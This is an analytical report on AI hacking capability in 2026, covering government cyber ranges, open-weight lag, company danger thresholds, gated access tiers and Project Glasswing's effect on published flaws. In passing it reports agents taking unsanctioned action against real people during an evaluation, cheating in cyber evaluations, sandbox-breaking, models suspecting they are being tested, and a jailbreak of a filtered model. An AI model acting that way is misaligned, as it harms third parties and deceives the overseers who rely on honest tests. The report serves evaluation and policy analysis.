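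An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that AISI worries models may become too capable for new ranges before it finishes building them.

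AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, none of which it had seen on its earlier ranges. Because there was no planted route, this is much better evidence of independent problem-solving than a completed run of The Last Ones. The models' success also fits OpenAI's own rating of both as "Critical", its highest level of danger for hacking.

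### The limits of Zero Energy

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from them. The costs cover only the models' computing. A criminal would also have to get into the network, set up the equipment and hide.

Most importantly, the test had no security team. The protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI system was there to investigate its warnings and shut the intruder out. The test therefore gives no evidence on whether the models could evade such a team.

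AISI also had to turn off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they did not work well inside the simulation. This probably made the attack easier, though AISI has not published a run with them on. The machines also lacked patches issued from September 2026 onwards, but many real organisations are at least as far behind.

The network was small, with no real users and none of the old, forgotten equipment that builds up in most companies. It was also entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins. Its simplicity could have helped the models by giving them less to explore, or hindered them by removing the easy openings that old equipment and careless users give intruders.

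A set-up error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world, though they had no login details. AISI described this as a position of "assumed compromise", according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The results therefore cover only the later part of an intrusion. The next version will test models from both outside and inside the network.

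AISI ran every attempt without internet access. Earlier in 2026, it had disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

AISI regards the results as a minimum, because better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or computing power. GPT-6.2 Astra won all 12 of its runs. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would do that only about one time in 20.

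### How fast the skill is growing

AISI tracks progress using time horizons. It records or estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each of its short tasks, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. At the revised rate, the time horizon would grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with nearly threefold at the earlier rate.

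Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend. At the faster rate, a model with a 16-minute horizon would take nearly two years to reach eight hours. Mythos Preview appeared about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model at the time, so the comparison overstates the improvement. AISI said it could not tell whether the two models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

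AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks are long enough to measure the best models, and the longest takes 12 hours. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words that a model reads or writes) so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. Results under the limit therefore understate what the newest models can do.

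The trend does not depend on any one model from before Mythos Preview, since leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data from the research organisation METR, which measures software engineering more broadly, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The two estimates use different tasks but many of the same models, so they are only partly independent.

Scores can also be too high, because a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut has not necessarily shown the skill the task was meant to measure. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

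The security company Irregular has tested models on real software and hardware as well as simulations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates on its FrontierCyber suite:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The gain from one model to the next is large, but GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the medium and hard challenges, so its perfect record on Zero Energy does not mean that it can break into anything. It also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human judgements of difficulty are evidently a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. AISI's time horizons have the same weakness.

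### How far open-weight models trail

The strongest hacking models have so far all been closed, meaning users can reach them only through a service their makers control. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the strongest closed models by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

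To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, AISI looked for an earlier closed model with a similar score and counted the months between the two releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the cyber ranges, it performed only about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled on the ranges because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going.

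The lag between open and closed models determines how long defenders have to prepare, because nobody can enforce safeguards on an open model. Until an open model catches up, defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws while most attackers have only weaker tools.

Repairs can take that long. Anthropic allows up to 135 days before it publishes the details of a flaw, and the median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to patch fully. If both periods ran in full, one after the other, repair would take 178 days, almost six months. That would be in time if open models were seven months behind, but about two months too late if they were four months behind. Many flaws need much less than 135 days, but half of the organisations took longer than 43 days to patch.

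Attackers may also steal or misuse closed models, so defenders may have even less time than the lag suggests. Organisations without access to the best models gain little from that time directly, but they benefit when their suppliers use it.

The lag of 4 to 7 months may not hold, because both models that AISI tested were catching up with models from before Mythos Preview. AISI warned that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the larger jumps that followed. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released on 16 July 2026 as its maker prepared to publish the weights, gives mixed evidence on this. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, about three months after a model first did so. Its average run reached step 17, close to Opus 4.6's result in February, so on that measure it was about five months behind. It was at least that far behind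 in building exploits, as it failed to gain full control with any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench.

The two open models in AISI's July test also cost less to run than the Claude models. A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was weaker on the ranges, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but its refusals did not hinder the testers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack the simulated network.

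If open models stay four to seven months behind, they should match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cites a lag of four to six months and gives the date only as "during 2027".

### Tests of defence

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the best-known test of AI as a defender, the AI Cyber Challenge, which lasted two years and ended in August 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. DARPA planted flaws in the code so that it could score the results. In the final, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted, and produced patches for 11 of these. The average cost was about $152 per task.

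Months before Mythos Preview existed, defenders with good tools could evidently repair most of the vulnerabilities they found, and at low cost. But the challenge ended when a system submitted a working patch, so it did not test the slower work of getting patches installed.

Defenders can use the same models to look for mistakes in how they have set up their systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI engineers did this with their own research platform in July 2026.

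*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested AI attackers against AI defenders in 23 matches. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its opponent's, and all the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent could log in as administrator, while the attacking agent had only the other machine's address. A match lasted 15 minutes, and a team lost points if its own services stopped working.

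The study compares how often the 46 teams succeeded in each role:

| Outcome | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender repaired a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and kept every intruder out | 15.2% |

Defenders were clearly ahead when any repair counted as success, but the two sides were close to equal once defenders also had to keep services running. The fall in the defenders' success rate from 54 to 24 per cent is the most informative result, because it quantifies Dave Chismon's point that defenders can break the systems they are protecting. More than half of the teams that repaired a flaw also had some interruption to their services, caused by the repair or by another change the agent made.

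Balassone and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between attackers and defenders on the strictest measure, but the sample is too small for that to be reassuring. Attackers succeeded 13 percentage points more often, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so the data are consistent with both no difference and a large advantage for attackers. The measures are also not quite equivalent, since an attacker needed only one way in, while a defender had to succeed at everything.

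The attackers were also weak. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, usually because neither team captured anything, and only one team took full control of its opponent's machine. The balance between attack and defence could be different with agents as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software used in the matches, and they urge defenders to adopt open-source tools of this kind. They chose their method of analysis before collecting the data, though, which makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison afterwards.

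### Whether AI makes people better attackers

None of these tests, including AISI's on Zero Energy, measures how much a model improves people's performance (uplift). That requires a trial in which similar people attempt similar tasks with and without the model.

Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters made people better at hacking, and published the result in 2024. It recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, 31 with experience of offensive security and 31 novices. Each volunteer attempted one hacking challenge using only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty using the internet and the model. Neither group did significantly better with the model.

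Everyone used the model in the second challenge, so any benefit from practice should have made it look more useful than it was, which strengthens the finding of little or no uplift. But with 31 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest gain. The model also dates from a time when, by AISI's account, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks, so the trial is a useful baseline but provides almost no evidence about the models of 2026.

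The results of models working alone give a rough idea of how much they currently help novices. A novice would almost certainly fail The Last Ones unaided, but one who could start the newer Mythos Preview and leave it running would succeed about 60 per cent of the time. Anthropic's engineers without security training had a similar experience when they woke up to a working exploit. But Anthropic did not compare them with a group that lacked the model or report how many such attempts failed. In a real attack, the novice would also have to get around the model's safeguards, gain entry to a network and avoid arrest.

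It is harder to infer how much AI models help experts. An expert could get a stalled model working again or direct it to the most promising part of a network, and the two might then succeed where neither would alone. But the expert could also waste time checking the model's mistakes. Only a trial with current models could show which effect is larger.

### What a range result predicts about a defended organisation

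A successful run on Zero Energy shows that a model can find a way through a well-designed network when nobody interferes. In a defended organisation, success also depends on how often the defenders notice the intruder and how quickly they act.

A model with the skill to complete every step of a 32-step attack, like the one in The Last Ones, could still be caught. If defenders had a 1 per cent chance of catching it at each step, it would get through 72 per cent of the time. If they had a 10 per cent chance, it would get through about 3 per cent of the time. A test range without defenders would give the same result in both cases. But at $168 an attempt, even a 3 per cent success rate would mean spending only about $5,000 on computing for each success, provided that failed attempts had no other consequences for the attacker.

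GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would fit between 5 p.m. and 9 a.m. the next day, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours, which would fit into a weekend. An organisation whose staff check security warnings only during working hours could therefore lose control of its network before anyone saw the warnings. A team on duty day and night would have many hours to catch the same attack.

There is some evidence that models can learn to evade detection. Irregular's shorter exercises cover evasion as well as attacks on networks and software, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once. But hiding from software in an exercise is easier than hiding for 15 hours from people who can change their defences, so these results don't establish whether models can do the latter.

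Nobody was defending the test network, which was unrealistic for a bank with a full security team but realistic for a small company without one. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. Haigh warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

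In April AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy added protective software but not responders. A fair test of a bank's defences would need people who can cut off a machine, reset passwords and call for help during the attack. It would also have to measure the harm done when they cut off the wrong machine.

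## AI companies' danger thresholds and limits on release

AI companies run many of the same tests as AISI on their own models, and they see more of the results. Developers often test a model before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again close to release, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The forum is a non-profit supported by six large AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Companies can also test models they never sell. Outsiders know about Anthropic's internal Model 2 only because the company disclosed it in August 2026. Anthropic said the model appeared to be stronger than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

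The companies also have a commercial interest in the results. Finding that a model is extremely good at hacking helps a company advertise it, but the company has to delay sales if it finds the safeguards too weak. Companies may therefore overstate both what a model can do and how safely they can release it.

### What the danger levels mean

OpenAI sets out its High and Critical levels in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A High model could increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical model could create new routes to it. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and it also requires them during the development of a Critical model.

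No known cyberattack has done this much damage. Two hundred billion dollars would be 20 times the White House figure for NotPetya, and 2,000 deaths would be 30 to 50 times researchers' estimate of the number of Medicare patients killed by ransomware between 2016 and 2021. But many smaller attacks could together reach the High level. If cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, as Anthropic suggested, criminals who used a model to do 40 per cent more damage for one year would add $200 billion. The Critical level also covers a model that could let a small group do this much harm by itself, because it can break into well-protected systems without expert help.

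The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' thresholds as they stood in January 2026. "Hardened" means deliberately secured against attack.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations |
| OpenAI, Critical | Build working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
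| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a fully patched company network from start to finish, automatically |

A test can come fairly close to settling whether a model meets OpenAI's or Meta's definition, because those definitions describe tasks. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets a threshold that also requires an estimate of harm, which depends on who would use the model and how well defenders would respond. Whether a model meets Anthropic's definition depends on what counts as "significantly". The forum acknowledges that companies have to use their own judgement in interpreting such words, and that nobody has settled how much evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

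Companies can also define the same label differently. Microsoft's Critical level includes any model that gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful help in finding and exploiting major flaws. Anthropic engineers without security training got such help from Mythos Preview overnight, but this alone would not meet OpenAI's definition of Critical. Most thresholds concern novices or fully automatic attacks. The forum notes that they generally leave out what a skilled, well-funded state group could do with a model, although such groups may be able to cause the greatest harm.

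### OpenAI's ratings in 2026

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber risk in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes this as a precaution, because the company had no definite proof that the model had reached that level. On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. On 18 August it announced a pause in some model work, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing it two days later.

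The seven months between the two ratings are at best a rough guide to how fast the models improved, because OpenAI gave the first rating without proof that the model qualified for it. The Critical rating is a stronger claim. Astra's success on AISI's Zero Energy range supports part of that claim, because finding a way through the network resembles planning and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target, though the network was undefended.

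The other half of the Critical definition, zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, is much harder for outsiders to check. The closest public evidence is Irregular's tests, in which Astra failed most of the hard challenges and all of the elite ones.

### A public version and a fuller version

Companies limit the danger mainly by selling one version of a model to everyone and a less restricted one to vetted customers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, share the same underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable, the public version, has classifiers, automatic filters that look for dangerous requests and block work such as writing exploits and penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). When they block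 a cyber request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

The filters cannot reliably tell defenders from attackers, because both make similar requests. A stricter filter therefore blocks more defensive work along with more attacks. Anthropic measured about 60 per cent fewer cyber blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the new safeguards are just as robust. Customers can confirm that Fable blocks them less often, but they cannot easily check whether it still stops as many attackers.

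Users found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards, for the earlier Fable 5, and the US government responded with export controls. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned on 1 July 2026. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked that jailbreak in over 99 per cent of cases, a figure that doesn't cover other techniques. At a 99 per cent rate, at least one of 100 independent attempts would still get through about 63 per cent of the time, so the company also has to notice repeated attempts and close the account.

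Verified defenders can get fewer blocks through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic expanded in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
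| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and payments between banks | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

Every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and damage in the physical world. Participants generally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse.

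Anthropic tested how much its safeguards block at each access tier by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The access tier evidently makes a large difference for users who ask openly, but the test does not measure how well the safeguards stop users who disguise the purpose of their requests.

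OpenAI has released Astra in a similar way. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full hacking abilities. OpenAI already ran Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme for verified defenders. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) describes it alongside Project Glasswing.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Amodei wanted to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (how reliably it behaves as intended). He said no particular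 incident had prompted the delay.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to a release. But in a passage Johnson quotes, Amodei's essay mentions a release delay separately, stating that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The paused release is more relevant to hacking because it keeps a finished model away from people who might misuse it.

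Anthropic's existing models stay on sale during the pretraining delay, so the delay doesn't limit what attackers can already do with them. It could still reduce the danger from theft, since a thief who copied a model's weights could use the model without any filter. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Six weeks is a meaningful delay when, as Amodei says, only a few months often separate the leading American companies, but a rival that keeps going could use the time to catch up.

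### Companies as their own judges

Anthropic sets its own danger thresholds and can change them. In February 2026 it dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell behind, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts anyone could write rules for risk reports that a company could not game. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised. But he values the reports because they often contain findings that embarrass the companies or alarm readers.

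Public bodies have checked some of the findings. CAISI and AISI tried to defeat several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, before and after release, and found a range of weaknesses, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. AISI and METR also tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. These checks are good evidence about abilities and safeguards, but the company still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and what to do about it. Amodei has called for laws that would let regulators block a release.

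The tests have also become harder to interpret. Compared with other recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

### Warnings as advertising

Critics say warnings of danger are a form of marketing, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Anthropic has built a story about safety that strengthens its market position. The blog Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that Anthropic's shares began trading only 11 days before Amodei announced the delay, and that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares jumped on the news,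 although index funds also had to buy them that day.

The delay was probably real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its October prospectus, and Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk. Amodei also said that holding Mythos back from February to June probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. That is his own estimate, and he acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people accuse the company of hype.

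The industry sometimes presents its models' abilities as unsurprising. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told Congress in June 2026 that Mythos Preview was roughly on trend. Researchers had predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a coding benchmark would reach 87 per cent a year later. The leading models scored about 80 per cent in early 2026, and Mythos Preview then scored 93. This account suits the industry, since lawmakers have less reason to rush if nothing surprising has happened. But Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend on AISI's cyber tasks, which measure hacking more directly than a coding benchmark does.

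A company's warning can be true even if its motive is marketing. That motive is a weak reason to doubt claims that outsiders have reproduced, such as the models' success on AISI's cyber ranges and the flaws that Mozilla fixed. It is a much stronger reason to doubt claims that only the company can check, including claims that its safeguards are good enough.

### Who gets through the vetting

Large organisations find it easier to qualify. For Red Team Access, a company's own test team can offer either the cybersecurity section of its annual report or a recognised security certificate as evidence. A small testing firm needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates and proof of recent work. Individual researchers cannot apply for this tier. Security firms also need separate approval to use the models for clients, which matters because small businesses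 often rely on outside firms for security.

Anthropic has made the lowest tier much easier to enter. Individuals can apply for Defense Access with proof of identity, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. It has also promised $35 million in credits for work on open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. That helps a volunteer who maintains a widely used program much more than it helps a town's water company if nobody there has time to apply or to act on what the model finds. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, therefore recommends giving such operators money and technical help as well as tools.

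### How long the limits can last

Open-weight models may make the limits ineffective. Their makers can copy abilities from a restricted model through distillation, training one model on another's answers. Meserole warns that distillation transfers the abilities but not the safeguards, so criminals can use an openly released copy without any filter. Vetting does not prevent this, although strict filters give a copier fewer hacking answers to train on.

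A limit on release is therefore best understood as a head start for defenders, of about four to seven months if the open-weight lag holds. It helps with any flaw they can patch in that time. Each stronger model needs a new head start, and the companies have to judge each time whether their safeguards are ready. Before releasing Fable, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. The jailbreak of Fable 5 suggests this was still partly true when Fable went on sale.

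## Project Glasswing and the record of software flaws

Researchers can use Project Glasswing to check whether a head start helps defenders, because Anthropic gave some companies early access to a strong model and others had none. Economists call this a natural experiment, since nobody designed it as a study but the two groups can still be compared before and after the launch. Anthropic picked the members for their importance, so they differ from other companies in many ways. Anthropic's exclusion of China and Russia is more useful for research, because that ban predates the model and had nothing to do with the state of anyone's software. Anthropic sells its models in neither country, and in September 2025 it also barred companies elsewhere whose majority owners are in places such as China.

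### Who got the model

The launch partners were Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase, Amazon's cloud business, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. They could use Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software. IBM announced on 19 May 2026 that it had joined.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. They included operators and suppliers in power, water, health care and communications, sectors the first group had barely covered. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack on that organisation alone could affect more than 100 million people.

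On 22 May Anthropic published its first results, reporting that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades on the usual scale. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic again gave few details, so the total depends largely on companies' judgements of their own software.

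### What the public record shows

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) looks for the programme's effect in public data. A public software flaw usually gets a CVE number and an entry in an international register, which gives the date, the product and often the finder. Mosk took all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026 and added 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. His Glasswing group consists of the eleven partners, IBM and Anthropic, and his main comparison group is 267 Chinese companies. He also added Russian firms to the comparison, but they published only ten flaws in the period he studied, so the results did not change.

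Using data for the year to September 2026, he compared how much each group's monthly count grew after the launch. The Glasswing firms published about 120 per cent more flaws than they would have if they had kept pace with the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra per firm per month on top of an average of 29. With only 13 firms the estimate is rough, and the data are consistent with a rise of about 45 to 230 per cent.

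Flaws with a high potential impact increased most, to about two and a half times their earlier number. Missing permission checks and similar mistakes, which no automatic test can confirm, increased about as much as the kinds that a crash or a scanner reveals. The increase does not seem to come from the firms publishing a backlog of old reports, because the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change.

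Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers, many of whom earn money by reporting flaws to software companies. They had no access to Mythos Preview and now competed with security teams that did. After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there, and about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other companies outside China. Researchers were as likely to be active as before. If they did shift their work to other companies, those without the model gained some protection as a result. The numbers per person are tiny, though. Those who had worked mainly on Glasswing code reported about one fewer flaw every two years, and part of that fall may continue a decline already under way in 2025.

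### How much of the rise Mythos Preview explains

The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison:

| Comparison | Rise in published flaws |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms, to September 2026 | 120% |
| The 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | about 90% |
| All Chinese firms, after separating out the effect of Claude Opus 4.6 | about 63% |
| 26 large firms outside China, to May 2026 | about 40% |

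Claude Opus 4.6, the public model that Anthropic released in February 2026, was also off limits to Chinese firms. When Mosk accounted for it, the part of the rise attributable to Mythos Preview fell by about half. He did not account for later American models, including Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5. The later months, when the gap was widest, are therefore better evidence about access to American frontier models in general than about access to any one of them.

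Outsiders' finds support this reading. The Glasswing firms' own teams went from about 4 published finds per firm per month to 32, which is hard to explain without a new tool. But finds in the same firms' code by individuals with no stated employer also rose, from about 11 to 33 a month. Most of the growth in outside reports came from people who had no published finds in 2024, so it is consistent with established researchers moving to other code. These people had access only to public models, so AI probably contributed a good deal to their success, but Glasswing did not.

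The 40 per cent figure from the last comparison probably understates the effect. It covers only April and May, and the rise relative to Chinese firms was also modest in the first two months. Some of the 26 firms may also have had the model, because Anthropic gave it to more than 40 organisations that it did not name at the launch. Anthropic's May update lists the internet company Cloudflare, one of the 26, among the successes, with 2,000 bugs found, 400 of them serious.

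Chinese firms also disclose flaws under different rules. Since 2021 they have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and they may not share the details with most foreign organisations. A constant difference wouldn't bias the comparison, but a tightening in spring 2026 would have lowered the Chinese count and made Glasswing look more effective. Mosk found no sign of a tightening. After the launch, Chinese companies published more of their own flaws, and more independent researchers were credited with finds in Chinese products. He acknowledges that public data can't show flaws that the authorities kept out of every database. There was a smaller distortion from VulDB, a private service that issues many of the CVE numbers for Chinese products. It issued 172 in April but only 18 in July, before recovering in August, which would have widened the gap for reasons unrelated to AI.

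### What attackers did with the extra flaws

To see whether attackers used the extra flaws, Mosk checked two catalogues of flaws known to have been exploited, one from the US government and one from the security company VulnCheck. The share of Glasswing flaws that attackers used within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 per cent, relative to the share for Chinese firms. The number of flaws they used did not change.

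The second result largely explains the first. Before the launch, the 13 firms published roughly 340 flaws a month, and attackers used about 6.5 of them, or 1.9 per cent, within three months. If the firms published 680 and attackers still used 6.5, the share would halve, but the firms' customers would face as many attacks as before. The fall in the share is also statistically fragile, because attackers used only eight Chinese flaws within three months of publication in the main comparison. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". The count is precise enough to rule out a doubling of attacks on the Glasswing firms' products, but not a moderate rise or fall.

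Mosk's data don't establish his abstract's claim that defenders fixed more flaws before attackers could exploit them. If defenders had fixed flaws that attackers were about to use, the number of zero-days in these firms' products should have dropped, but it stayed at about four a month. Six months may be too short to see a drop, because attackers probably built most of those exploits before April. For now, the data show that the newly found flaws were mostly ones that nobody was attacking.

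The extra flaws were still usable. Compared with the 26 large firms, the number of Glasswing flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds, in line with disclosures. A standard scoring system that predicts attacks rated the new flaws as dangerous as the old ones. Attackers had more usable flaws but exploited no more of them, as one would expect if they were short of skilled labour and picked only the most profitable. AI might remove that limit. The result comes from a period when defenders had the stronger models, so it is a poor guide to what attackers would do with comparable ones.

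### How soon attackers strike

Attackers move quickly on the flaws they choose to exploit. Mosk tracked flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 until late October 2026. Of the 221 Glasswing flaws that attackers are known to have used, 57 per cent were already in use on the day of publication and 76 per cent within 90 days. For most other companies, the median time to the first evidence of an attack was 17 days. For Chinese products it was 175 days, partly because the American catalogue concentrates on equipment in US government networks.

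The other 98 per cent of Glasswing flaws had no known attack at least seven months after publication. A security team needs only a handful of patches urgently, but it often finds out late which ones. Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday June 2026* (2026), a review of Microsoft's monthly security release, notes that the US government added several of May's flaws to its list of exploited flaws within days of their publication.

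It is still unclear whether AI has shortened this interval. Mosk found only five Glasswing flaws published since the launch that attackers began using in the 90 days after publication, too few to estimate a trend.

### Finding faster than fixing

In May Anthropic stated that finding flaws no longer limited progress, and that the limit was how fast people could check, report and patch them. Its figures for open-source software show where the work piles up. The company had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects:

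| Stage, by 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Not every flaw at one stage came through the stage before, because Anthropic passed some on unchecked when maintainers asked for them. The number of patches was low partly because the scan was recent and maintainers still had most of the usual 90 days left. But some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write fixes fast enough. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Companies fixing their own code were much quicker, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a different Anthropic tool and a weaker model.

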